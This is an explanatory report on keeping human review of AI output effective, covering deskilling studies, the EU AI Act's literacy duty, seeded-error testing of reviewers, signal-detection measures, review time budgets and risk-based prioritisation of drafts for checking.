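Finished work may not show who has learned the skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. The site's practice records contained signs that some users were using AI in place of practice. Among users with no link to the major student competitions, those with stronger signs of this improved more slowly, but this was not true among competitors. The researchers suspect this is because people who haven't learned the skill don't qualify for contests that ban AI. The study is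 observational, and unusually able programmers may differ from other users in many ways.

### Managers' practical wisdom

Researchers can score programming and colonoscopy against right answers. But managers also need to judge which objection matters or how staff will react to a change, and they learn this mostly from experience. In the *Academy of Management Review* (2026), Lindebaum, Balasubramanian, Ashraf and Haack propose a model of how AI affects this practical wisdom, or *phronesis*. The University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026) summarises two paths.

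A manager under intense time pressure may use AI as a shortcut. A manager who does this stops asking questions, seeking other views and learning from the people involved, and gradually becomes less able to judge without the AI. Lindebaum and colleagues call this "epistemic de-skilling". For example, an executive with ten minutes to decide on a contractor might ask a chatbot whether a regional manager's objection is serious, when a phone call would have taught the executive something about the region.

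On the second path, the manager expects to have to justify the decision. The AI can't fully explain its recommendation, so the manager has to work out the missing reasons and uses the AI to test assumptions and alternatives. The researchers call this "epistemic up-skilling". It takes more effort, and they expect it to be harder to achieve.

The model is a theory, not a finding from an experiment on managers. It is useful because it traces the problem to how an organisation sets deadlines and asks for reasons, which senior managers can change. But the second path depends on managers noticing gaps in an explanation, and language models are good at producing explanations that seem complete. Executives who have to justify a decision quickly may also ask the AI to write the justification for them.

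Accountability can also backfire if staff have to justify only their disagreements with the software, as in the Polish job centres. To get the benefits Lindebaum and colleagues describe, an organisation could have the executive explain the Contractor B decision aloud, without reading from the AI's text, and take colleagues' questions about the northern region.

### Choosing between the remedies

*Training with AI failures* gives people practice with errors they rarely see in normal work. If the AI names the wrong policy in one file in 1,000 and a handler reviews 20 files a day, the handler will see that error about once every 50 working days. A practice set of 30 files with six such errors lets the handler see as many in an afternoon as in about 300 working days.

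The set should consist mostly of correct summaries, and the trainer should score both the errors handlers catch and the correct summaries they wrongly change. Otherwise handlers may learn to distrust everything. They also need to see the answers soon after each decision, since feedback seemed to help the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. An organisation could borrow the format from *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, which describes three-hour sessions with 30 minutes of theory, 90 minutes of small-group work on a realistic case, and a discussion in which the groups compare their answers. Those sessions teach people to recognise ethical problems, so the organisation would have to supply its own examples of AI errors.

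*Scheduled work without AI* is meant to keep experienced people in practice. Aviation is the usual model, because pilots who mostly supervise an autopilot still need to be able to fly by hand. Regulators have encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually when conditions allow. Johnson's suggestion that staff do one case in ten without AI would provide this practice as well as a baseline.

The Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason to doubt that such work is enough. After the AI was introduced, the 19 doctors still did 648 colonoscopies without it, or about 34 each in three months. If the AI did cause the decline, regular unaided work did not prevent it. Unaided cases may need to be designed as practice, rather than being ordinary work with the software off. For example, the handler could set a payout alone, then compare it with the AI's figure and later with the repair bill.

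People may also use AI in sessions meant to exclude it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in a second pilot with stricter warnings. An office should therefore have its software withhold the AI's output in cases chosen for unaided practice, and explain to staff why the practice is worth their time.

*Having juniors draft before they review* is meant to build skill that recruits don't yet have. A new handler would price a few hundred claims from the original files before seeing any AI figures. The recruit could ask an AI to explain a policy term or criticise a finished draft, but would set the payout personally. This resembles judging before seeing the AI's answer ("Giving people evidence that does not come from the AI"), but the aim is to teach the recruit rather than protect one decision.

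Results from the communication trial and from the programmers who asked only about concepts support this order of work, though neither study tested it in an office. Its main drawback is that recruits produce less in their first months, just when an AI could make them look most productive, so managers will be tempted to cut the unaided period short. A fixed number of claims is also a crude rule, since some people need 100 and others 500. A test of unaided skill better shows when someone is ready ("Measuring whether human judgement is still reliable").

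Which training should come first depends on the staff's experience. New recruits should start with drafting, because people who can't price a repair will gain little from a list of the AI's pricing errors. Experienced staff should probably start with AI failures, because the evidence that experts follow wrong suggestions is stronger than the evidence that they lose their skill.

### What the EU's AI-literacy duty requires

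The AI literacy duty in Article 4 of the EU's AI Act covers all providers and deployers of AI systems, so an insurer in the EU has to comply even if its claims tool isn't high-risk. It originally required them to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" of staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. This change already applies, unlike the delayed rules for high-risk systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

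Employers still have to consider what their staff already know, where they will use the AI and whom it will affect. But under the new text, they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy. The lawmakers justified the change by saying that a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

Before the amendment, the European Commission advised that asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient", and that whether staff needed formal training depended on the circumstances. That advice was based on the article's old wording, so some of it may no longer apply. The amended article requires the Commission to publish practical examples of compliance.

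For high-risk systems, Article 26 will go further than Article 4 by requiring trained overseers. Article 4 doesn't cover the ability to do the work without AI. An insurer could comply with it by running a sensible course every year and still have nobody who can settle a burst-pipe claim when the software fails.

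## Measuring whether human judgement is still reliable

Training records and most of the figures that offices already collect can't show whether a claims handler would notice a wrong summary. The most common of these figures is the override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change. A low rate, such as the 0.58% in the Polish job centres, could mean either that the software is excellent or that reviewers approve whatever it produces.

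A higher override rate is also hard to interpret. In the benefits office described earlier, the AI drafts 400 decisions a day and gets 40 of them wrong. If reviewers correct half of these errors and spoil 3% of the correct drafts, they change about 31 drafts a day and leave about 31 wrong decisions. If they instead changed 31 drafts at random, the override rate would be the same, but they would fix about three errors, spoil about 28 correct drafts and leave about 65 wrong decisions.

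A record that someone clicked "approve" shows little about whether their judgement is reliable. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, treats rejections as solely automated when a hiring manager merely clicks through the low-scoring applicants.

Asking people how much they trust an AI doesn't show whether their judgement is reliable. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may trust a system that merely agrees with them, or rely on one they distrust because they have no choice. A long period without scandal isn't good evidence either. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term *calibration debt* for a growing gap between how much people rely on an AI and how much they have good reason to. They argue that severe failures may be too rare to correct this gap. Their claim is an argument, not a measurement, but it is a good reason to test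 reviewers before something goes wrong.

### Measures of reliance

Most experiments on reliance record a person's answer before and after they see the AI's. Suppose the claims office does this for 200 files, with handlers deciding in each case whether the policy covers the damage.

| Handler's first answer | AI's answer | Files | Handler right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 150 | 150 |
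| Wrong | Right | 30 | 21 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 1 |

These 200 files give a different impression depending on the measure.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all answers | 181/200 = 90.5% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ first answers that differed from it | 24/42 = 57% |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | Right final answers ÷ first answers that differed from the AI's | 30/42 = 71% |
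| Relative AI reliance | Switches to a right AI answer ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right | 21/30 = 70% |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong | 9/12 = 75% |
| Catch rate | AI errors corrected ÷ all AI errors | 10/20 = 50% |
| False overturn rate | Correct AI answers changed ÷ all correct AI answers | 9/180 = 5% |

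The agreement and switch fractions don't depend on who was right. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance do, but they leave out the files where the handler and the AI agreed from the start, so they isolate the AI's influence well but are a poor measure of the final decisions. Handlers let ten AI errors through. In three of those files they changed a right answer to match the AI's wrong one, and in the other seven they had already made the same mistake. A refresher on policy exclusions might help with those seven, but a warning about automation bias would do little.

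"Overreliance" can be calculated in more than one way. Under the definition used here, handlers accepted 10 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, a rate of 50%. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix uses the narrower definition from the first section. It divides the three right answers that handlers abandoned by all 42 initial disagreements, which gives 7%. An office should therefore check which formula was used before comparing its results with a published study or a supplier's claims.

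For amounts of money, researchers use the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |AI's answer − first answer|.

A handler who first enters £3,000, sees the AI's £2,400 and settles on £2,600 has moved £400 of the possible £600, a weight of 0.67. This shows how far the AI moved the handler but not whether it moved them closer to the truth. (The appendix misprints this formula and the one for relative self-reliance. The versions here follow the usual definitions.)

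Recording a person's first answer can change how they judge, so a sample of files handled this way may not represent the rest. Most of these measures also assume a single right answer that a person accepts or rejects, but a summary can get some facts right, such as those about the policy, while getting others wrong, such as those about the kitchen. The office can score each important fact in a summary separately.

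### Planted threats at airports

Calculating a catch rate requires knowing which outputs are wrong, and seeded errors make this possible. Airports have long used a similar method, called *threat image projection*. Real bombs and guns rarely appear in passengers' bags, so software at many airports adds a stored image of one to the X-ray of a real bag. According to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this gives screeners regular practice and feedback and measures their performance. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

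The planted images aren't always convincing. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of them from one European airport, where screeners normally detected 88%. Of the 600, 34% looked artificial or showed an unrealistic situation. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and others lay where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images that showed loose items in a tray but only 8% of those that showed a bag.

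A screener who learns to recognise fakes could score well and still miss a real bomb. The researchers didn't test for this, and they conclude that the method still serves its purpose because two thirds of the images looked realistic. But a high score on planted images isn't enough. According to Good Morning America, undercover US government teams got weapons or explosive materials past airport screening 95% of the time in an earlier round of tests. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 88%, since it comes from another country and covers the whole checkpoint, but it is a good reason to use more than one kind of test.

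### Planting errors in an office

The best seeded errors are modelled on the AI's own past mistakes, which an office can collect from appeals, audits and staff reports. In the benefits office, a good seeded error might be a draft that ignores a payslip in the file. A misspelt name would be too easy to spot and would teach reviewers to look for the wrong thing. Someone outside the team should check that each seeded draft contains one clear error, that the file contains evidence of it, and that nothing else about the draft looks odd.

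Even careful imitations may be easier to spot than the AI's real errors. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual paper on AI in software security, proposes a ratio that would reveal this:

ρ = miss rate on the AI's own errors / miss rate on errors seeded independently of it.

If ρ is 1, reviewers miss seeded errors and the AI's own errors equally often. Suppose they miss 50% of the seeded errors, but an independent audit finds that they missed 70% of the AI's own. Then ρ is 70/50, or 1.4, and reviewers catch 30% of the AI's own errors rather than the 50% that the seeded errors suggest. Ghanem reports no experiment with the ratio, but an office that already audits some finished cases can calculate it with little extra work.

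The number of seeded errors determines how precise the result is. If reviewers catch a share p of n seeded errors, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the true share, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

| Seeded errors caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 24% to 76% |
| 10 of 20 | 30% to 70% |
| 25 of 50 | 37% to 63% |
| 100 of 200 | 43% to 57% |

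Fifty seeded errors are a reasonable start for assessing a team but far too few to judge individuals. If ten reviewers see five each, a reviewer who catches two could have a true catch rate anywhere from 12% to 77%.

How often the office plants errors also matters, because people miss rare errors more often. Riz à Porta and colleagues attribute this to a shift in response tendency, meaning that screeners who hardly ever see a threat become less inclined to report one. Planting five errors a day in the benefits office would only raise the share of wrong drafts from 10% to 11%. But if the AI were 99% accurate, there would be only four real errors a day, so planting five more would more than double the total and might make reviewers unusually alert. In that case, the office should plant one a day for fifty working days. Airports plant extra threats to keep screeners alert. An office can do the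 same with errors, but its catch rate during heavy seeding won't reflect its catch rate in an ordinary week.

Seeded errors must never reach a claimant. The office needs a register of seeded cases that reviewers can't see, and software that holds each of those cases whatever the reviewer decides. At the end of each day, someone restores the correct drafts, checks the register against outgoing letters and payments, and tells reviewers which cases were seeded. If the software can't hold cases reliably, the office can use copies of closed cases with the personal details changed. The office also shouldn't plant an error that a reviewer might act on before submitting the case, for example by phoning a claimant to say their benefit has stopped.

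Staff should know in advance that the office plants errors, roughly how many, and what it will do with the results, but not which cases contain them. ICO's *Human review* lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one way to check that a reviewer's input is meaningful. Staff who discover such a test by accident may reasonably conclude that the office is trying to trap them. Airports use individual scores to send people for retraining, but an office that plants few errors should publish only team results and use individual ones for private coaching.

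### The benefits office's results

Suppose the benefits office plants 50 errors over ten working days and its reviewers correct 25. The catch rate is 50%, with an interval of 37% to 63%. This is well above 27%, the catch rate at which review breaks even when the false overturn rate is 3% ("Deciding where a human decision adds anything").

However, the 3% is also an estimate, and an error in that estimate matters more because there are nine correct drafts for each wrong one. To measure the rate, Ghanem recommends including cases known to be free of errors. If the office includes 300 of these and reviewers wrongly change nine, the rate is 3%, but the interval runs from 1.6% to 5.6%. The break-even catch rate could then be from 14% to 50%, so the office couldn't be confident that review helps.

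Having independent experts recheck every draft that reviewers changed in a week would give a better estimate with less work. At about 31 changes a day, that is 154 drafts. If 54 of those changes had made a correct draft wrong, out of roughly 1,800 correct drafts that week, the false overturn rate would be between 2.3% and 3.9%, and the break-even catch rate between 21% and 35%. The lowest plausible catch rate, 37%, is above that break-even range. This calculation treats the AI's 90% accuracy as known, so the experts should also decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's drafts.

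### Telling errors apart and being willing to overrule

The reviewers missed half the seeded errors, and the remedy depends on why. They may have been unable to tell wrong drafts from right ones, or they may have had doubts about the wrong drafts but approved them anyway. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, distinguishes between these explanations.

The theory assumes that every draft looks suspicious to some degree, and that wrong drafts look more suspicious on average. The reviewer changes any draft that looks suspicious enough to pass a personal threshold. Two numbers describe the reviewer:

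d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false overturn rate)

criterion = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false overturn rate)].

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.03) is −1.88. For the benefits office, d′ is 0 − (−1.88) = 1.88 and the criterion is −½ (0 − 1.88) = 0.94.

*d′* (pronounced "d prime") measures how much more suspicious wrong drafts look to reviewers than right ones, on average. Reviewers can't tell the two apart when *d′* is 0, but can do so fairly well when it is 1.88.

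The *criterion* is the reviewer's threshold for acting. At 0, reviewers would miss errors at the same rate as they spoiled correct drafts. A positive criterion means they need stronger grounds to overrule the AI than they would at 0. With the same d′ and a criterion of 0, these reviewers would catch 83% of errors instead of 50%, so many of the errors they let through probably looked somewhat suspicious to them. A high criterion alongside a good d′ therefore points to reluctance to overrule the AI rather than inability to spot errors.

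Two imaginary teams show why an office needs both numbers. Both catch 20% of errors.

| Team | Catch rate | False overturn rate | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits office | 50% | 3% | 1.88 | 0.94 |
| Team A | 20% | 0.3% | 1.91 | 1.79 |
| Team B | 20% | 10% | 0.44 | 1.06 |

Team A can tell correct AI drafts from incorrect ones as well as the benefits office can, but it rarely overrules the AI. Its manager should look at how the organisation treats people who do. Encouraging Team B to overrule the AI more often would mostly spoil more correct drafts, because the team can barely tell them from incorrect ones.

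Reluctance to overrule isn't always a fault, because with a criterion of 0 the benefits reviewers would also spoil 17% of correct drafts, or about 63 a day. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the best criterion is the natural logarithm of the number of correct drafts per wrong one, divided by d′. Here that is ln(9)/1.88, or about 1.17, so these reviewers would be slightly too willing to overrule. If a missed error does three times as much harm as a spoiled draft, the best criterion falls to ln(3)/1.88, or about 0.58, and they would be too reluctant. An office has to decide how serious each kind of mistake is before it can tell whether reviewers should overrule more or less often.

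The method can't distinguish reviewers who are reluctant to overturn drafts from those who don't check them all. A reviewer who opens only half the files, and judges those perfectly, will also have a catch rate of 50% and few false overturns, so the formulas would wrongly classify them as able but reluctant. The office can identify reviewers who aren't checking by recording whether they opened the evidence, such as a payslip. It can also ask reviewers to rate how doubtful each draft seemed. Those who mark a seeded draft as doubtful and still approve it are reluctant.

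### An indicator for each condition

A poor catch rate doesn't show which of the five conditions has failed. Ghanem lists seven requirements for effective human review, each with an indicator. The table groups most of those indicators under the five conditions and adds others where Ghanem's leave gaps, mainly on outcomes, caveats and reporting.

| Condition | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
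| Access to truth | Share of decisions with a judgement recorded before the AI's answer, and how often the two differ. Share of decisions whose outcome reached the reviewer | First judgements almost always match the AI's, or nobody learns the outcomes |
| Visibility of distortion | Missing fields in a sample of decision records, such as the source, the AI's uncertainty or rejected options. Share of key caveats the approver can name | Records are complete but approvers can't name any condition behind the decision |
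| Agency | Median review time against the time available, and the length of the queue. Override rate against the AI's measured error rate. Time needed to stop the system in a drill | A competent review takes six minutes and the queue allows four |
| Psychological safety | Share of noticed errors that staff report. Edmondson's survey scale | Reviewers correct errors without telling anyone |
| Training | Catch rate on seeded errors when working without AI help, tested regularly | The rate falls from one test to the next |

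Several of these figures are easy to misread on their own. If first judgements rarely differ from the AI's, both may be right, or reviewers may be guessing what the AI will say. Seeded errors help distinguish the two, because a genuine first judgement should differ from a wrong draft fairly often. A short review time may be a sign of skill, so the office can compare it with how long a competent person needs for the same files when not rushed ("Choosing how fast to decide" covers what to do if there isn't enough time).

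An office can also use seeded errors to measure how many AI mistakes reviewers catch but don't report. If reviewers correct 25 seeded errors but report only five of them as AI mistakes, the reporting share is 20%. This works only if the office waits until the end of the day to reveal which cases it seeded, so that reviewers have time to report them. The share may be low because reviewers are afraid to report mistakes or because the form is tedious, and a survey can help find out which.

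### What surveys can add

Edmondson's 1999 scale is a sensible starting point because it is short and many researchers have used it. Team members rate seven statements about their team, which cover whether:

- the team holds mistakes against people
- members can raise problems and difficult issues
- people reject others for being different
- it is safe to take a risk
- it is difficult to ask for help
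- nobody would deliberately undermine a colleague's efforts
- colleagues value and use each person's skills.

Agreement with the statements about mistakes, rejection and asking for help is a bad sign, so the office reverses those three scores before averaging. On a scale of 1 to 7, a 6 becomes a 2. The office should compare teams, or the same team over time, because no particular average proves that a team is safe. An anonymous survey can't fully hide who gave which answers in a team of four, so someone outside the team should collect them.

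None of the seven statements mentions AI. A newer scale does, but leaders use it to report on their own behaviour. In *Measuring AI Leadership*, Akben and Coyne (2026) developed 108 items in 36 groups of three. One group, Open AI Voice and Dissent, covers whether leaders make it safe to question the AI's output. Others cover asking for help with AI, handling AI-related mistakes and questioning the AI's assumptions.

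Akben and Coyne tested the scale's items on 590 responses from leaders and then confirmed its structure with 601 others. The dissent items seem to measure something different from general psychological safety. But the statistical fit was weaker for the part of the questionnaire that contains them, and Akben and Coyne haven't published the wording of the items, so an office can't easily inspect or adopt them.

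A larger problem is that the leaders rated themselves, giving an average of 5.75 out of 7 for encouraging dissent about AI and 6.04 for making it safe to ask for help. Nobody surveyed their teams, who might have given quite different scores. The leaders also rated their organisations' results in the same survey, so those who rated everything favourably would make the two appear related. Their scores for themselves were most closely related to AI adoption, which doesn't show that people use AI well.

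Surveys can reveal fears that click logs can't, but they can't show whether people speak up or whether they are right when they do. An office could ask managers and their teams the same questions and compare the answers. If a manager gives themselves 6 for welcoming objections and the team gives them 3, the gap is useful to know about, whoever is right. The office would still need the seeded errors to find out whether anyone notices when the AI is wrong.

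### Who should run the assessment

A manager whose bonus depends on the catch rate shouldn't choose the seeded errors. Ghanem recommends that reviewers and whoever is accountable for the system be separate from the team that builds or operates it, and the same reasoning applies to the people who test the reviewers.

Airport security in the United States provides some evidence that independent testing gives more reliable results. The Transportation Security Administration's inspection office and its unit in charge of day-to-day screening both ran covert tests. Defense Daily reports that GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the inspectors' results were of good quality, while the operational unit couldn't ensure the quality of its own. The agency was moving the operational unit's tests to the inspectors, partly to make the data more valid, according to GAO's *Aviation Security*. The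 two also tested different things and chose their tests differently, so independence may not explain the whole difference.

Independent testers still need complete data. GAO found in 2016 that some airports hadn't reported their screeners' test results as required, and that officials didn't systematically analyse the results for national trends. Part of the reason, GAO explains, was that incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploads kept results from threat image projection out of the national database. An office should therefore have results sent automatically to the person who analyses them.

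In the benefits office, an internal auditor could run the assessment with an experienced caseworker from another region. The caseworker knows what a realistic error looks like, and the auditor doesn't report to the head of benefits. A small organisation could swap testers with a similar one.

### Signs of gaming

People who know they are under test may improve their scores without improving their judgement, and often without meaning to cheat. Ghanem advises keeping the test cases secret and rotating them. An office can also look for four patterns:

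- Reviewers catch 80% of seeded errors that the office has used before and 45% of new ones. They have probably been warning each other or remembering.
- The catch rate on seeded errors rises, but appeals and audits find as many real errors as before. Reviewers may have learned to recognise the fakes.
- Overrides jump just before the monthly report. Reviewers may be trying to look active, and independent experts should check whether those changes were right.
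- Written reasons become identical, or first judgements appear within seconds of opening a file. The form has become a formality.

Each pattern also has innocent explanations. Identical reasons may mean that the AI keeps making the same mistake. The tester should look at some of the cases before accusing anyone.

### When to change or end the review

The office should decide before the test what it will do about each possible result, because afterwards almost any figure can look acceptable. It also needs a minimum catch rate for serious errors, such as wrongly stopping someone's only income, because reviewers can reach the break-even catch rate overall and still miss most of these errors.

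| Result | What it suggests | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The interval for the catch rate includes the break-even rate | The test was too small | Plant more errors before deciding |
| Catch rate clearly below break-even | Reviewers change drafts on too little evidence | Give them better evidence, or have them review only the kinds of case where they do improve the result |
| Above break-even, but too few serious errors caught, with a high d′ | Reviewers are reluctant, or don't open the files | Check the logs, then fix the blame, the override form or the time allowed |
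| Above break-even, but too few serious errors caught, with a low d′ | Reviewers can't recognise the errors | Use the remedies in "Training people and keeping their unaided skill" |
| Still below break-even after a change and a second test | The review isn't working | End it in its present form |

An office that ends a review still needs to guard against the AI's errors. If the errors are tolerable without review, the office can let routine drafts through, have experts audit a random sample, and move staff to appeals. Ghanem predicts that where volumes are high, auditing a sample of actions that stay within set limits will catch more errors than requiring a person to approve every one. Nobody has yet tested this prediction directly, and it assumes that the organisation can undo mistakes quickly. If the AI's errors aren't tolerable, the office should stop using it for those decisions, and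 it must stop if the law requires effective human oversight that the office can't provide.

Ghanem recommends measuring again whenever the model changes, since an update can remove the errors that reviewers had learned to find and introduce others. The benefits office could repeat the full test after each update and at least twice a year, and seed a few errors every week in between. If reviewers then miss, say, eight in a row, the office shouldn't wait for the next full test. Reviewers who catch half of all errors would miss eight out of eight by chance only once in 256 tries.

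## Choosing how fast to decide

Reviewers who catch half the seeded errors when they have time to open the files may catch far fewer when they are rushed. Almost everything that makes review reliable takes time, but organisations often introduce AI to save time. An organisation therefore has to decide how long a review should take, and which decisions to review when there isn't time for them all.

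### Where the time goes

Suppose a careful review in the benefits office takes six minutes. The reviewer spends three of them reading the payslips and bank statements, one and a half deciding the award before the AI's draft appears, and one comparing the two and writing down the reason and any caveats. One draft in twenty also needs a ten-minute conversation with a colleague, which averages half a minute per draft. (These figures are invented, as are all the others for this office.)

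If the office allows 2.7 minutes per draft, a reviewer can't finish reading the documents. They will probably skip steps where nobody would notice the omission, such as opening a payslip when the software doesn't record which files people open, rather than leave an obvious gap like an empty box on a form.

Extra time helps only if reviewers spend it on something useful. In *AI Knows Best*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. When they saw only the AI's verdict, people took six or seven seconds per item. When the AI also explained its verdict, they took 10 to 13 seconds and were not significantly more accurate. An office that is short of time could therefore reduce the time spent reading AI explanations before the time spent reading payslips.

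### What haste does to reviewers

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which people solved logic puzzles about prescribing medicines to sick aliens. Some saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, some saw it after giving a first answer, some had no AI, and some got a random mix. To create time pressure, the researchers put two countdown timers on the screen, one for the session and one for each puzzle.

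In the larger experiment, with 316 people, those under time pressure worked faster and overrelied more on the AI when its advice came first than in the other conditions. People without timers showed no such pattern. In the other experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. After working under pressure, they behaved much the same without the timer. If that also happens in offices, reviewers who learn to rush in a busy month may not slow down when it ends, although we can't tell from a 20-minute session how long such a habit lasts.

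Some people also overrelied on the AI more than others, and their behaviour in the first half of a session predicted their behaviour in the second. In an exploratory analysis, the group that overrelied less was more accurate with AI help than either people or the AI alone. Swaroop and colleagues suggest slowing down the group that overrelied more by showing them the advice only after they have answered. An office that already seeds errors could use the results to decide who needs this, if it has enough results for each person.

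A newer pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found a smaller effect. The average weight of advice among its 28 participants rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it, and participants with more clinical experience relied on the AI less. If a claims handler first enters £3,000 and then sees the AI's £2,400, a rise of 0.06 moves the handler's final figure another £36 towards the AI's. That may do no harm, since following good advice quickly is sensible, but it is a problem when the advice is wrong and the reviewer has no time to find out.

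There is also evidence from real jobs, though it isn't about AI. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after certain promotions. Examiners then searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. A promotion may change other things too, but these results are what one would expect if people with less time approve more.

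Tiredness can have a similar effect even when the schedule seems to allow plenty of time. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who oversee AI agents and training them to recognise their own fatigue. Their position paper reports no trial of either measure, but an office could easily test rotation by planting errors in the morning and late afternoon and comparing how many are caught.

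### 400 drafts and 18 hours

*Flow-by-Flow* gives a simple rule for whether careful review is possible at all:

number of items × time per item ≤ reviewer time available.

The benefits office has 400 drafts a day, and reviewing each for six minutes would take 40 hours. Its reviewers have 18 hours between them, or 2.7 minutes per draft. Suppose reviewing at that speed cuts the share of errors they catch from 50% to 25%, while they still spoil 3% of correct drafts. The office could instead review only the 100 riskiest drafts. Suppose those contain 25 of the day's 40 errors.

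| Plan | Hours | AI errors corrected | Correct drafts spoiled | Wrong decisions sent out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| All 400 in a hurry | 18 | 10 | 10.8 | 40.8 |
| The 100 riskiest, carefully | 10 | 12.5 | 2.3 | 29.8 |
| All 400, carefully | 40 | 20 | 10.8 | 30.8 |

Hurried review of every draft takes all 18 hours and leaves slightly more wrong decisions than no review, because its 25% catch rate is below the break-even rate. Careful review of the 100 riskiest drafts takes 10 hours and leaves about 30 wrong decisions.

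As with the unusual drafts in "Deciding where a human decision adds anything", reviewing every draft would do no better, even if the office had the 40 hours. In the other 300 drafts, reviewers would correct 7.5 errors but introduce errors into about 8.6 correct ones.

The comparison depends on how haste affects the false overturn rate. Hurried reviewers may change fewer drafts, both right and wrong ones. If the false overturn rate also halved, to 1.5%, hurried review would leave 35.4 wrong decisions, which is better than no review but clearly worse than reviewing the riskiest 100 properly. The office can settle the question by measuring both rates at both speeds.

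### What would break this result

The office has to know which drafts are risky. If the 100 drafts it picks contain *k* errors, the number of wrong decisions it sends out is

40 − 0.5k + 0.03(100 − k) = 43 − 0.53k.

If the 100 drafts chosen for review contained 25 errors, the office would send out 29.8 wrong decisions. If it chose the 100 at random, they would contain about 10 errors and it would send out 37.7 wrong decisions. With fewer than six errors among them, the review would introduce more errors than it corrected.

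An AI's uncertainty can help identify risky cases. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), AI judges marked the entries in two datasets as correct, incorrect or uncertain so that people could check the likeliest mistakes first. The datasets' accuracy rose fastest during the earliest checks. Entries marked uncertain were mostly less accurate than those marked incorrect, so people should check those early too. But Xu and colleagues found that on some tasks the AI was equally confident whether it was right or wrong, so an office has to test any ranking on its own cases.

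It should also test the ranking on cases that weren't used to build it. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which looks at AI tools in regulated firms, found that estimates made with hindsight understated the amount of review needed by a factor of about 2.7. A manager can easily find a rule that covers last month's errors, but the rule may miss next month's.

A count of errors also ignores how much harm each one does. Suppose a routine draft has a 5% chance of being wrong and a risky one has a 25% chance. If *H* is the harm from an AI error, measured against the harm from spoiling a correct draft, and *p* is the chance that the draft is wrong, the expected gain from a careful review is

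0.5pH − 0.03(1 − p).

With H = 1, the gain is 0.10 for the risky draft and slightly below zero for the routine one. But if the routine draft would stop someone's only income, and a mistake would do six times the usual harm, its gain rises to 0.12 and it should go first. The office should rank drafts by likely harm, which depends on how likely an error is, how much damage it would do, and how easily someone could undo it.

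The office also needs to check some of the drafts it doesn't normally review, or it won't notice if they get worse. The ten-hour plan leaves eight hours, enough to carefully check 80 of the other 300 drafts, chosen at random. These checks correct about as many errors as they create, so their purpose is to measure the drafts' quality. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) describes a similar approach in an audit of 56,198 web pages from German health insurers. An AI sorted the pages by how much they seemed to need review, and the audit also sampled lower-priority items to test the cutoff.

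The sample can mislead if the office takes its reviewers' corrections at face value. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that one human check per item generally can't establish an AI's accuracy if nobody knows how reliable the checkers are. Here, reviewers would change 5.4% of sampled drafts if 5% were wrong, and 7.7% if 10% were wrong. A doubling of the AI's error rate would look like a rise of less than half. An office that has measured its reviewers can correct for this:

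true error rate = (share changed − false overturn rate) / (catch rate − false overturn rate).

For the higher figure, this gives (0.077 − 0.03)/(0.50 − 0.03), or 10%. Having experts decide the sampled cases is slower but needs fewer assumptions.

### When equally accurate systems need different amounts of review

How much review an organisation needs also depends on which AI it buys, and advertised accuracy is a poor guide to this. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI systems answer 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan, and rate their confidence in each answer. Answers above a set confidence level would be accepted, and the rest would go to a clinician. For each system, the researchers looked for the level that needed the least clinician review to make 76% of final answers correct. They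 chose the level on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time on its own, and Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. To reach the 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. In an office with 400 drafts a day and six minutes per review, a gap that size in review rates would add nearly four hours of reviewing a day.

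The gap arises because people can concentrate on a system's errors when the system is less confident in its wrong answers. The number of confidence levels matters too. Some systems used as few as five, which left few places to set a threshold.

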